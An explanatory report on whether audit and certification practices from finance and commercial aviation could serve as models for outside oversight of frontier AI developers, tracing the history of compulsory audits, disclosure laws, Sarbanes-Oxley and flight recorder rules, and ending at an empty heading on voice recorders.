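# Can audit and safety oversight from finance and aviation work for AI developers?

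## What the two industries check, and why AI is compared with them

Companies that sell shares to the public must let outside accountants examine their accounts, and companies that build airliners must satisfy a government regulator before the aircraft can carry passengers. Investors and passengers bear the risk but lack the access and training to check a company's books or engineering files themselves, so they rely on somebody who has both. People who use, buy or invest in AI are in much the same position with the companies that train the most capable models. Those companies publish claims about how dangerous their models are and how well their safeguards work, but outsiders can confirm little of it. Researchers looking for a remedy have often turned to finance and aviation, where people have spent decades building systems of checking, some of which have failed.

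### Audit, assurance and certification

An audit checks an organisation's claims, systems or conduct against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. The criteria must be set in advance because otherwise, according to ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, an auditor would not know what information to collect. Much useful scrutiny is therefore not auditing. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, credit journalists and academics with exposing serious failures in AI systems, but note that such work does not conventionally count as an audit.

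Assurance is the degree of confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who cannot check for themselves. Accountants define it in terms of three parties. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the accountancy institute for England and Wales, lists them: the practitioner who does the checking, the responsible party who answers for the information, and the intended users of the report. At least one user must be someone other than the responsible party, so a report that only the company's own managers will read gives no assurance in this sense, however careful the work.

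How much confidence an assurance report can give depends on how much work the practitioner does. The AUASB, which sets auditing standards in Australia, separates reasonable assurance, where the practitioner gathers enough evidence to give an outright opinion, from limited assurance, where the practitioner does less and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement, meaning one large or serious enough to change a reader's decision. Financial audits offer reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute. The standards also distinguish between attestation engagements, where someone else, usually the company, does the measuring and the practitioner judges the result, and direct engagements, where the practitioner does the measuring. An outsider's review of an AI developer's own test results is close to attestation, while running new tests on the model is closer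 to a direct engagement.

Certification is a statement by an independent body that a product, process or organisation meets set requirements. ISO/IEC uses "declaration" for a company's statement about its own product, and "accreditation" for another body's confirmation that a certifier is competent. An ordinary certificate carries no legal guarantee by itself. In aviation, however, type certification is a regulator's approval of an aircraft design, and an airliner may not carry passengers without it.

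It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party audit, a company checks its own products. In a second-party audit, a customer, or someone the customer hires, checks a supplier, usually to see whether it is keeping to a contract. For example, a public agency might test software for bias before buying it. A third-party auditor is neither the company nor its customer, though the company may pay it.

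Official sources disagree about whether regulators are second or third parties. ISO/IEC list consumer-protection regulators as second parties because they represent users. ERA, the European Union's rail agency, counts government agencies as third parties, and ISO (2025), in draft guidance on auditing, classifies statutory and regulatory audits as third-party audits. Third party seems the more natural label in aviation, since a regulator that approves an airliner is not buying it.

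Under the ISO/IEC definitions, a consultant who acts for a company and under its control is doing first-party work, although many people would call any outside firm a third party. Raji and colleagues reach a similar view. They argue that an audit may be impossible to tell from a company checking itself if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may look at, and has to do little about the findings. Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they audit. So calling an auditor a third party means little unless one knows what other rules bind it.

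### Statements at intervals, designs before use

In a financial audit, a company's managers prepare statements of what it earned, owns and owes. An outside accounting firm examines the records behind them and the company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing and catching errors or misconduct), and gives an opinion on whether the statements are free of material misstatement. Audits normally take place once a year, without interrupting the company's business. The opinion covers the statements, not the merits of the business, so a company that is losing money can get a clean opinion if its managers report the losses honestly. In the United States, private firms do this work, and a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects the firms.

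Aviation oversight starts earlier, before a new aircraft enters service. The regulator, in the United States the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), examines the design, and the manufacturer has to support its case with simulation and flight tests. Once the aircraft is flying, airlines and manufacturers must report accidents and serious incidents, and the National Transportation Safety Board, a separate agency, investigates. Government is much more involved than in finance. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, found public bodies heavily involved at every step of aviation audits, although the FAA also relies on delegation, letting a manufacturer's own staff make certification findings on its behalf.

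People want to copy aviation mainly because of its safety record. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) puts the rate at one commercial airline accident per two million flights and attributes this record to years of joint effort by manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators. It is difficult to say how much any single mechanism contributed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) adds that the industry had its own incentive to make flying safe, because far fewer people would fly if it were dangerous. An AI company may have less of this incentive if its product harms people who never bought it.

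Neither industry's approach obviously fits AI as a whole, and which one fits better depends on the claim being checked. Something like a financial audit seems suited to checking whether a developer ran the safety tests it said it ran, because that is a question about past conduct. Whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon is a question about a product, and people would want it answered before release.

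### What an AI developer publishes, and who checks it

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level. Brundage and colleagues include companies up to about a year behind the best. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training on data adjusts these numbers until the model can write, program or carry out tasks. Customers mostly use a system built around the model, such as a chatbot, and the developer can change either at any time. One model may serve hospitals, banks and schoolchildren at once, whereas an airliner has a single use.

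Two kinds of document matter most for outside checking. A system card, which the developer issues at release, describes a model's capabilities, the tests run on it and its safeguards. A safety framework sets out in advance which risks the developer tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. Brundage and colleagues compare the system card to a company's financial statements, and the developer's safety and security measures to its internal controls. The comparison is helpful, but accountants prepare financial statements under a common set of rules, while developers have had wide freedom to decide what to include in a system card. Some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, and many omit details of method.

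Developers do most of the checking themselves, but outsiders have done some. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, both government bodies, tested models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, did something closer to a financial auditor's work when it reviewed a report by the developer Anthropic on the risk of sabotage by its models.

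These were exceptions. Brundage and colleagues reported that, as of December 2025, developers took part in outside evaluations voluntarily and most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. They also reported that developers who did give more access could substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. They concluded that frontier AI auditing in the full sense, with deep access to non-public information, did not yet exist.

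### Five features of an audit system

The word "audit" covers such different arrangements that comparing industries requires finer categories. Raji and colleagues provide these in their 2022 survey, which covers US schemes ranging from nursing-home inspections to toy testing. They break each scheme down into five features, which the table applies in outline to finance and aviation.

| Feature | What it settles | Financial audit | Commercial aviation |
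|---|---|---|---|
| Target and scope | Who faces a check, and on what | Public companies; their statements and controls | New aircraft designs; later, accidents and incidents |
| Independence | Who picks and pays the auditor, and for how long | The company picks and pays; the lead partner must rotate | A public regulator, with some work delegated to the manufacturer |
| Privileges | What the auditor may see, and what legal protection the auditor has | Confidential records | Design data and test results; evidence from accidents |
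| Professional standards | Who may audit, and by what method | Qualified accountants, under auditing standards | Regulators and their delegates, under airworthiness rules |
| What follows | What anyone must do with the result | A published opinion | Approval or refusal; safety recommendations after accidents |

The research behind these features comes from many fields and varies in strength. The main danger in setting an audit's scope is vagueness. For example, when US regulators gave companies guidance on disclosing climate risks, some disclosed nothing, some used boilerplate and others gave hard figures. Raji and colleagues suggest that an auditor of an advertising platform should ask whether it violates particular provisions of the Fair Housing Act, rather than just whether it is biased. On independence, they find strong evidence that auditors are more lenient with clients who choose and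 pay them.

Raji and colleagues regard access as the weakest point in AI auditing. Every scheme in their survey gave auditors some way to see confidential information, but outside researchers studying AI systems have met legal threats. Facebook, for example, sent a cease-and-desist order to a New York University team studying how it delivered advertisements. Audits can also fail when access is only partial. One study found that inspections by the accounting firm PwC had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and the interviews beforehand. Companies can give auditors access without handing over trade secrets. Raji and colleagues cite NIST, the US standards institute, which has tested companies' face recognition models through a custom interface that helps protect those secrets.

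Professional standards matter because auditors looking at the same facts can disagree. Food inspectors in one study differed on how to apply the health code 60 percent of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. But very detailed standards can backfire by encouraging auditors to tick boxes. The evidence on publishing results is mixed, since one study found that food businesses complied better once their inspection results became public and others found no such effect. Raji and colleagues concede that their survey is selective and that the features may interact. For example, access may only help when the auditor is also independent. That seems a serious limitation for anyone hoping to adopt only one feature.

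### How AI researchers have used the comparison

Early comparisons were about companies auditing themselves. In 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google, proposed that AI companies run internal audits before launch, using aerospace methods such as design checklists and systematic lists of the ways a product could fail. They also noted that aerospace firms work from documented requirements that an auditor can trace, while AI teams work in fast, repeated cycles and often leave no such record. That difficulty has grown since. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to audits by outsiders, as in the survey of audit schemes described above.

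Mökander (*Auditing of AI*, 2023) traced the history of financial and safety audits and warned that the analogy with finance "only goes so far", because people who reason by analogy tend to carry over assumptions without noticing. He argued that AI needs audits of both the technology and the company's processes, which researchers had mostly studied separately.

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that the AI field was copying fixed standards when it should copy the standing bodies that write and revise the rules in accounting, nuclear power and pharmaceuticals. They thought a fixed standard for AI audits would be out of date within a year or so, and that a proliferation of such standards would be actively harmful.

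Brundage and colleagues came closest to a full design in January 2026, when they proposed private auditors under public oversight and a graded scale of assurance. They took the idea of an auditing profession and its concepts from finance, and used aviation mostly as a warning about manufacturers that certify their own work. Several of the authors belong to organisations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which would presumably have a place in the market the paper recommends. This is a reason to look closely at the case for private auditors over public ones, though it does not make the argument wrong.

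Mökander's warning suggests judging each borrowed mechanism by asking what conditions make it work in its original industry and whether AI meets them. A financial audit, for example, needs rules that determine whether a figure is wrong. Brundage and colleagues point out that verifying a developer's claim is worth little if the claim is only that "we thought about safety before deploying this system".

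A financial audit also requires records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that AI developers often regard documentation as optional and too slow for the pace of their work. Approval of an aircraft design relies on the design staying much the same between the test and the flight. Where AI fails to meet a condition, the reason matters, because a law could more easily require developers to keep records than prevent a model from changing.

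## How outside audits became compulsory in finance, and who resisted

Many companies hired outside auditors before any law required it. Governments made audits compulsory in stages, usually after investors had lost a great deal of money, and at most stages companies or stock exchanges objected to the cost and the interference. Economists who have tried to measure whether compulsory audits helped investors still disagree.

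### Shareholder auditors in Britain, secrecy in America

Britain made audits compulsory for registered companies with the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which required them to keep accounts, show shareholders a balance sheet and appoint auditors. The auditors did not have to be accountants. An 1845 Act covering railways required an auditor to own at least one share in the company. Parliament seems to have seen the auditor as a shareholder monitoring the directors rather than as an outside expert.

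The railways exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Investors put enormous sums into railway shares in the mid-1840s and, after prices fell, began to ask where the money had gone. In 1849 shareholder committees established that George Hudson, who ran several of the largest lines, had paid dividends out of capital, which made poor businesses look profitable. The committees brought in professional accountants to do the work the amateur auditors had not done. Parliament nevertheless dropped the general audit requirement in 1856, reasoning that companies and their shareholders could settle such matters between themselves. It then reintroduced compulsory audits in stages, tightening the rules for railways in the 1860s, requiring audits of many banks in 1879 after the City of Glasgow Bank collapsed, and extending the requirement to registered companies generally in 1900.

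American companies faced much weaker rules, and some of the largest published nothing. When the New York Stock Exchange asked the Delaware, Lackawanna and Western Railroad for information in 1866, the railroad replied that it made no reports and published no statements. Henry Havemeyer, head of the American Sugar Refining Company, told a federal commission in 1899 that people who bought shares should look out for themselves. Companies had some business reason for secrecy, since competitors also read published accounts, but secrecy also suited managers who traded in their own companies' shares.

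State governments and the exchange tried to get companies to report. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) describes why these efforts failed. A company that disliked one state's rules could move its legal home to another, and states competed for the tax revenue and jobs. Enforcement officials lacked money and expertise, and the exchange enforced its own rules weakly.

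### The crash, the exchange and the accountants

The stock market crash of 1929 led to political pressure on the stock exchange. The Senate began investigating it in 1932, and in January 1933 the exchange announced that companies applying for a listing would have to supply audited accounts. The rule applied only to new listings from 1 July 1933, and companies already listed kept to their old agreements until the law overrode them a year later. The exchange may have hoped to show that it could regulate itself, although accountants had also been pressing it for better reporting.

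The Securities Act of 1933 required companies selling new securities to register them with the federal government and supply audited accounts. While the Senate was considering the bill, it was still unclear who would do the audits, and some senators were interested in using government auditors. Arthur Carter, the president of New York's society of certified public accountants, told a Senate hearing that April that independent accountants should do them. He answered "Our conscience" when Senator Alben Barkley asked who audited the accountants.

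Congress gave the work to private accountants anyway. Carter's testimony probably helped, as did the difficulty of building a government corps of auditors from nothing. The result was unusually favourable to accountants. The PCAOB's *Remarks to the Council of Institutional Investors Informal Accounting and Auditing Group* point out that a company raising money from the public must hire an independent accountant, but does not have to hire a lawyer or an underwriter.

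The exchange fought the second law much harder. A bill introduced in February 1934 extended the reporting duties to companies whose shares already traded, and it put the exchanges under federal supervision. Richard Whitney, the exchange's president, wrote to member firms and to the heads of listed companies, warned that the bill would give Washington control over American business, and proposed a supervisory board with seats for the exchanges. Brokers and companies sent Congress many protests.

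They won some concessions. Congress created a new agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), instead of giving the job to the Federal Trade Commission, which many on Wall Street feared more. It also let the Federal Reserve set the limits on borrowing to buy shares. But the campaign did not stop the disclosure rules, probably because of the Senate investigation. Its lawyer, Ferdinand Pecora, had spent a year getting bankers and brokers to describe in public how they had profited at their customers' expense.

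The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 did much more than require audits. According to Binz and Graham, it also let the SEC prescribe how companies prepared their reports, a power that later led to the accounting rules American companies still use. The Act allowed investors who had relied on false statements to sue, and it put the burden of proof on the company. In the first four years, the SEC obtained 288 permanent injunctions against 657 firms and individuals, and the Justice Department secured criminal convictions of 403 defendants.

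### What the mandate changed

Most of the companies covered by the 1934 Act already had auditors. Binz and Graham cite a count by the economists Daines and Jones, who found that 92 percent of the firms that published accounts before the Act had them audited. The figure leaves out firms that published nothing, so the share of all listed companies was presumably somewhat lower. *Public Company Auditing Around the Securities Exchange Act* (Bourveau, Breuer and colleagues, 2021) uses several decades of annual reports and also finds that most public companies had audits before the mandate, and that they were already choosing auditors for their independence and competence.

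The mandate therefore cannot have done much by increasing the number of audits, but it may still have changed how useful audits were. Bourveau and colleagues found significant changes in the content of audit reports, although Binz and Graham summarise an earlier draft of their paper as finding no substantial effect on content. The law also applied to the companies that had held out, which were the ones investors had most reason to worry about. About 40 percent of the companies in Binz and Graham's sample published accounts without revealing their sales before the Act, compared with only 6 percent by 1938.

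In 1934 most large companies were already buying audits from an established profession, and Congress added common rules and penalties. AI developers have had far fewer in-depth outside checks, so a mandate for AI audits would have to create most of the supply of audits as well as the obligation to get them. That seems harder, and the ease with which accountants adapted to the 1934 Act is weak evidence that AI evaluators could do the same.

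### Whether investors gained from the 1934 Act

The economist George Benston thought the Act had achieved very little. *In Defense of a Federally Mandated Disclosure System*, which takes the opposing side, quotes him in 1969 calling the idea that earlier disclosure was inadequate "folklore". Benston had searched the literature of the period for references to fraud and found no sign that it was more common before the Act than after. The historian Joel Seligman later criticised Benston's search method and concluded that fraud had been much more common before the Act. The comparison is difficult partly because insider trading and price fixing were often legal at the time, so writers of the period would not have called them fraud.

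Benston's main test, published in 1973, compared companies that had kept their sales secret until the Act forced them to disclose the figure, 38 percent of the sample, with companies that had already been publishing it. If investors valued the missing information, shares in the two groups should have behaved differently once the law took effect. Benston compared their abnormal returns, which are gains or losses not explained by movements in the whole market, and their betas, which measure how strongly a share moves with the market. Neither changed significantly. *Required Disclosure in the Stock Market* (Sommer, 1973), a speech by an SEC commissioner, presented what its subtitle called "the other side".

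Other early studies did find effects, but sceptics and defenders of the Act interpreted them differently. After the Act, share prices became less volatile and companies defaulted less often on their bonds, while average returns stayed about the same. Sceptics took this to mean that the rules had pushed small, risky companies off the exchanges without making shareholders better off. Defenders thought it showed that companies had become safer and better run. Another economist, Chow, found that when news made the Act more likely to pass, share prices fell and bond prices rose. This is consistent with the Act protecting lenders at some cost to shareholders.

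Binz and Graham argue that these studies measured the wrong thing. Returns over months or years in the 1930s reflect many events besides a disclosure law. Honest accounts can also lower a share price as easily as raise it, so the average return is a poor measure of whether the accounts were informative. Binz and Graham looked at the three days around each company's earnings announcement and measured how far the share price moved for a given change in earnings. If investors trust the figures more, the same news should move the price further.

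Their sample covered New York Stock Exchange companies from 1930 to 1938, divided into Benston's two groups, those that had withheld sales figures and those that had not. They subtracted the change in investors' reactions in the second group from the change in the first, to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally. Reactions increased more at the companies that had withheld sales figures. The two groups had not differed significantly before the Act, which makes it less likely that an older trend explains the result.

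Companies began disclosing sales gradually over several years, but investors' reactions changed all at once and then stayed about the same. The effect was also larger in industries and states where the SEC brought more enforcement actions. Both findings suggest that penalties had more effect than the newly disclosed sales figures. Binz and Graham say that they measured one benefit and none of the costs. Their result is therefore compatible with Benston's, since accounts could have become more believable without shareholders gaining overall.

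Evidence from before the Act shows that disclosure can help even when it is voluntary. Barton and Waymire (2004) found that companies with better financial reporting before the 1929 crash suffered smaller falls in their share prices. No federal law required that reporting, so the result is stronger evidence for good reporting than for a mandate. It may even count slightly against a mandate, since it suggests that managers had a reason to report well without one. But companies that chose to report well may have been sounder in other ways, and the study does not show what would have happened if more secretive companies had been forced to do the same.

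### The extension of 1964

The 1934 Act left a large gap because companies whose shares traded over the counter, through dealers instead of on an exchange, could avoid all its reporting duties if they had made no substantial public offering since 1936. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) reports that many companies large enough to list on an exchange did not, and that people widely believed they were avoiding disclosure. In 1949 a senator introduced a bill to close the gap, but Congress had other priorities.

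A study by the SEC finally led the Senate to act. In 1962, as part of a general review of the stock markets that Congress had commissioned, the agency examined a random sample of over-the-counter securities. More than a quarter of the companies had issued no financial report that year, and 73 percent of the companies' mailings to shareholders for director elections did not name the candidates. The SEC published the first part of the review in April 1963, and the full Senate passed a bill that July.

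The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Association of Manufacturers lobbied against the bill, arguing that compliance would be expensive and that government should leave business alone. The president of the American Stock Exchange estimated that it would cost most of the companies covered $1,500 to $3,000 a year, which Congress seems to have found persuasive. Companies listed on that exchange already reported, so the exchange had little to lose from tougher rules for its competitors. Disputes over exemptions and size limits held up the bill in the House for months before it became law in August 1964.

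The amendments gave economists a better test than the 1934 Act had, because they affected otherwise similar companies to different degrees. Some over-the-counter companies had to take on four new duties: registering with the SEC, filing regular audited accounts, sending shareholders proper information before votes, and reporting insiders' trades. Others already did the first two and had to add only the last two. Companies on the exchanges already did all four. Greenstone and colleagues collected share prices for 1,196 over-the-counter companies by hand, mainly from old issues of *Barron's*, and compared the groups.

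Companies that had to begin all four duties had the largest gains. From the law's proposal until it took effect, their shares returned 11.5 to 22.1 percent more than those of comparable exchange companies, after adjustment for size and other standard influences on returns. Their shares also rose by about 3.5 percent in the weeks around the news that each company had begun to comply. A general rise in the market is unlikely to explain this, because the news came at different times for different companies. As a check, the economists found no unusual returns in the following year, when investors learned almost nothing new about the law.

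The larger of these gains over exchange companies is not distinguishable from zero without the statistical adjustments. Audited accounts were also only one part of the package, so the study cannot isolate their effect. Shareholders may have gained only what managers lost, for example if managers could no longer profit from trading on inside information. Greenstone and colleagues acknowledge this and say their result is necessary but not sufficient to show that society as a whole benefited.

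Battalio, Hatch and Loughran raised a more direct objection in 2011. Binz and Graham report that the three found most of the affected companies had already been filing accounts with the dealers' own association. They also found no rise in share prices when over-the-counter companies announced plans to join the New York exchange, which would have brought the same duties. If the companies were already disclosing this much, it is hard to see why the law would have raised their value by 11 percent or more. Investors may have put little trust in voluntary accounts, since state courts had generally held that they could not sue an accountant for negligence unless they had dealt with the accountant directly.

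In 1999 regulators extended the same duties to the smallest companies still trading over the counter. Greenstone and colleagues cite research by Bushee and Leuz, who found that many of these companies left the trading system rather than comply, and that leaving was associated with a 6 to 25 percent fall in their market value. The companies that stayed saw their share prices rise and their shares become easier to trade. These were tiny businesses, worth about $9 million on average.

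All of these studies use share prices to measure the benefit, which makes sense when the law protects shareholders. An equivalent test for AI would be much harder to run. If compulsory audits made a model less likely to harm third parties, the developer's share price might not change, or might fall.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the cost of section 404

The next large expansion followed the accounting scandals at Enron and other companies in the early 2000s. Accounting firms and business groups resisted the stronger reform bills in early 2002. That June, the telecommunications company WorldCom admitted misstating billions of dollars of expenses, and resistance collapsed. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month by 423 votes to 3 in the House and 99 to 0 in the Senate. PwC, one of the largest accounting firms, has called the financial reporting system "a child of crisis", as quoted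 in NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability.

Section 404 of the Act caused the longest dispute. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess each year whether the company's internal controls over financial reporting work, and 404(b) requires the outside auditor to give an opinion on that assessment. Auditors had previously looked at controls mainly to decide how much to check the accounts. Now they also had to report on the controls, which required much more testing and documentation.

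The SEC badly underestimated the cost. In 2003 it forecast about $91,000 a year per company for the managers' assessment, excluding auditors' fees. Financial Executives International, an association of finance directors, surveyed 217 companies after the first year and found an average total of $4.36 million, including those fees. The figures are not directly comparable, since the surveyed companies were also much larger than average and the association was campaigning for lighter rules, but these differences seem unlikely to account for a gap of nearly fifty times.

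Companies objected to the auditing standard as well as the law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2007) told the SEC that it had been calling for a revised standard and clearer guidance for managers. That year the PCAOB replaced the standard with one that let auditors concentrate on the areas where a serious error was most likely. In a later SEC survey, companies subject to both parts of section 404 reported that their average cost fell from about $2.9 million to $2.3 million after the change. Some of the original cost therefore came from the auditing standard, and regulators could reduce it without repealing the law.

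Small companies won much larger concessions. The SEC's *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (2026) recounts how the agency repeatedly delayed section 404 for them between 2003 and 2009. Congress then permanently exempted them from the auditor's opinion in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and in 2012 it exempted most newly listed companies for up to five years. There was some case for this, because a Government Accountability Office study found that compliance cost smaller companies more relative to their size. But the SEC accepts that the auditor's opinion makes managers' statements about controls more reliable and can uncover serious weaknesses that managers missed or misdescribed.

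Some commenters told the NTIA they wanted a version of section 404 for AI, in which public companies would assess their controls over AI risk every year and auditors would attest to the assessment. The experience in finance suggests that early cost estimates for such a scheme deserve suspicion, even when they come from its supporters, and that the first auditing standard will need revising once people have used it.

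### The proposals of 2026

On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed loosening its rules to let companies report their results twice a year instead of every quarter. Brady, Breheny and colleagues (2026) say in *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* that this would be the biggest change to periodic reporting since 1970. The proposal would leave the annual audit in place, because auditors give quarterly figures only a lighter review.

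Investors have objected in very large numbers to the SEC's plan for semi-annual reporting. Keep It Quarterly, a campaign group, counts more than 200,000 public comments in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) and cites an Ohio State University tracker that found 99 percent of them opposed. Almazora's *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt* (2026) reports that professional bodies, including the CFA Institute, which represents investment analysts, warned that investors would know less and pay more. On 24 November, when the plan was still a proposal, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) reported that a group of Wharton professors thought the SEC had overstated the plan's benefits and understated its harms.

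A second proposal, of 19 May, would cut back outside auditing. The toughest requirements now apply to companies with at least $700 million of publicly held shares. The proposal would raise that threshold to $2 billion and exempt every company below it from the auditor's opinion on internal controls, according to Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Simplify Filer Status for Public Companies* (2026). Cooley's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations* (2026) notes that those companies would still need an audit of their accounts and a yearly assessment by their own managers. The SEC argues that the burden of regulation is one reason the number of companies filing domestic reports fell from 6,996 in 2004 to 5,976 in 2024.

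The exemption would cover 80.8 percent of public companies but only 6.5 percent of the value of publicly held shares, according to SEC estimates in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. Such a large exemption is tolerable in finance because shareholders in a small company can lose only what they put in. An AI developer with few customers and little revenue could still release a dangerous model, so a similar exemption for AI would probably have to depend on what a developer's models can do rather than on the size of its business.

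## How aviation came under safety regulation, and what its industry resisted

In finance, companies and stock exchanges mostly opposed federal oversight, whereas American aircraft makers and airlines asked for it. Their later disputes with the government were often over particular equipment, such as the recorders that airliners carry to help explain a crash.

### Why the industry wanted a regulator

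In the early 1920s, the US federal government could not license pilots or decide whether an aircraft was fit to fly. Airlines could not make a profit from passengers alone, according to *Taking Off* (Johnson, 2011), a history of American aviation policy between the wars. A 1925 law offered them steadier income by letting the Post Office pay them to carry mail, but they still needed passengers who were willing to fly.

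Many aviation leaders thought federal rules would give the public confidence, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Their opponents distrusted government interference or wanted to leave the matter to the states. President Calvin Coolidge appointed a board to study the question, and it favoured federal rules. He signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926. The FAA (2012) attributes the Act to the urging of industry leaders, who believed that aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action.

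The Act required the Secretary of Commerce to license pilots, certify aircraft and their major components, and investigate accidents. It also required him to promote air commerce, lay out air routes and operate navigation aids, so airlines got a valuable public service along with the new rules. By early 1929 the government had lit the whole transcontinental route with beacons so that pilots could follow it at night.

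The first rules were easy to comply with. Owners, pilots and mechanics had until May 1927 to apply for licences and could keep flying until July while they waited, though they could be fined $500 for not applying. William MacCracken, the lawyer who was the Act's main architect and first enforcer, offered the first pilot's licence to Orville Wright, according to the FAA's profile *William P. MacCracken, Jr*. Wright declined, saying he did not need a piece of paper to prove he was first.

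Many people in the 1920s were afraid to fly, so a government certificate could help sell tickets. AI companies have found customers without one, so they have less reason to ask for a regulator on these grounds.

### The crashes that led to new powers

The Aeronautics Branch, the office that enforced the Act, at first kept the results of its accident investigations secret. On 31 March 1931 an airliner lost a wing over Kansas and crashed, killing everyone on board, including Knute Rockne, a famous football coach. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission reports that public scrutiny forced the Branch to give up its secrecy. The Branch eventually blamed a design flaw and banned the model from passenger service until the maker corrected it.

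Another crash killed Senator Bronson Cutting in 1935. Congress investigated, and so did the Branch, by then renamed the Bureau of Air Commerce. The Bureau also wrote the safety rules and ran the navigation aids, so it was partly judging its own work.

The Civil Aeronautics Act of 1938 moved these duties to a new authority outside the Department of Commerce, which also decided which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Safety was only part of the reason. In 1934 the government had cancelled the airlines' mail contracts after accusations of favouritism and had the Army fly the mail. Twelve people died in eleven weeks of Army flights. When the airlines got the work back, their contracts lasted only a year. Time's *Transport* describes the industry as ready to cheer the new authority, which promised more security. Control of routes and fares also limited competition, so the same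 law gave the airlines both safety oversight and commercial protection.

A reorganisation in 1940 divided the work between the Civil Aeronautics Administration, which ran air traffic control, and the Civil Aeronautics Board, which wrote the safety rules and investigated accidents. Neither had the means to keep up with the growth of flying after the war. On 30 June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board. Both crews were flying under visual rules, which made them responsible for spotting other aircraft. The FAA's chronology (2022) records 65 midair collisions in the United States between 1950 and 1955.

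A House subcommittee had opened hearings on the federal role in aviation five days before the accident, but the collision made reform much more urgent. Funding for air traffic facilities rose from $16 million in fiscal year 1956 to $75 million the next year. In May 1957 a presidential adviser, Edward Curtis, warned of "a crisis in the making" and recommended an independent agency to manage civil and military traffic together. The Air Transport Association, which represented the airlines, endorsed the idea in November.

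Two more collisions led Congress to create the Federal Aviation Agency, later renamed the Federal Aviation Administration. An Air Force fighter hit an airliner near Las Vegas on 21 April 1958, killing 49 people, and a military trainer hit another airliner over Maryland on 20 May, killing 12. Senator Mike Monroney introduced the bill to create the agency the next day, and President Eisenhower signed it on 23 August. The agency gained control of the airspace for both civil and military aircraft and took over safety rules from the Civil Aeronautics Board. The Board still determined the causes of accidents, so writing safety rules and investigating accidents were now the work of separate bodies.

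The airlines' support for the 1958 Act is not very surprising, because the Act's most important new power was over military pilots, who had been flying through the same airspace as airliners, and taxpayers paid for the radar. Airlines were less enthusiastic about rules that required them to buy equipment.

### Flight data recorders and the airlines' objections

A flight data recorder records an aircraft's movements in a form that can survive a crash. The Civil Aeronautics Board first required some airlines to use a simple version in 1941, after several accidents, but withdrew the rule in 1944 because airlines could not maintain the devices during wartime shortages. The Board imposed a second rule in *Flight Recorders for Scheduled Air Carrier Operations* (1947), saying that recorders were now available. None proved reliable enough, and the Board withdrew that rule too, one day before it would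 have taken effect.

James Ryan, an engineering professor at the University of Minnesota, solved the problem by working with General Mills, a food company that had moved into precision equipment during the war. Their recorder used needles to scratch speed, altitude and vertical acceleration onto moving foil. By 1955 the Board thought a suitable device existed and asked for comments on two options, one covering all large airliners and the other only those designed to fly above 25,000 feet.

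Supporters thought recorders might have been of some value in about 25 percent of the accidents the Board's analysts had studied. Opponents said the share was very small. They estimated that recorders would cost the scheduled airlines about $9 million over five years, and cited the two withdrawn rules as evidence that the devices were unreliable.

The Civil Aeronautics Board's *Flight Recorders* (1957) was a compromise. It required recorders from July 1958, but only on large aircraft certified to fly above 25,000 feet, which in practice meant mainly the new jets. The Board accepted that recorders cost too much for smaller and older aircraft, whose behaviour was already familiar. Jets were more expensive and carried more passengers, so a recorder added proportionately less to their cost, and airlines had little experience of flying them. Regulators removed the altitude limit in 1960.

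The rule attracted new manufacturers, including Waste-King, which made kitchen garbage disposals. Its engineer said in Invention & Technology's *Black Box* that the company simply worked from the government's specifications. A Waste-King recorder helped investigators reconstruct a collision over New York in December 1960, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *On This Day, The Black Box Proved Its Worth*. This precedent is somewhat encouraging for AI, where a mandate for audits would have to create most of the supply of them. But the 1947 recorder rule failed because no reliable device was available, and an AI rule could fail in the same way if it requires tests that nobody yet knows how to do well.

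Getting better recorders took much longer. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took over accident investigation in 1967. *Aviation Recorder Overview* (Grossi, 2006), which the NTSB published, describes three decades of requests for upgrades, which the FAA repeatedly refused because of the cost. A 1972 rule required recorders to take many more measurements, but only on aircraft designs approved after September 1969. Boeing could therefore keep building 727s and 737s with recorders that met the 1957 standard.

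The FAA tightened the flight recorder rules for older designs in 1987 and 1988, after several prominent accidents. Two unexplained 737 crashes then showed that investigators needed to know how the pilots had moved the controls. After the second, near Pittsburgh in 1994, the NTSB urged the FAA to require every 737 to record those movements by the end of 1995. The FAA agreed to require the additional data but gave airlines until August 2001.

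### Voice recorders and the pilots' objections

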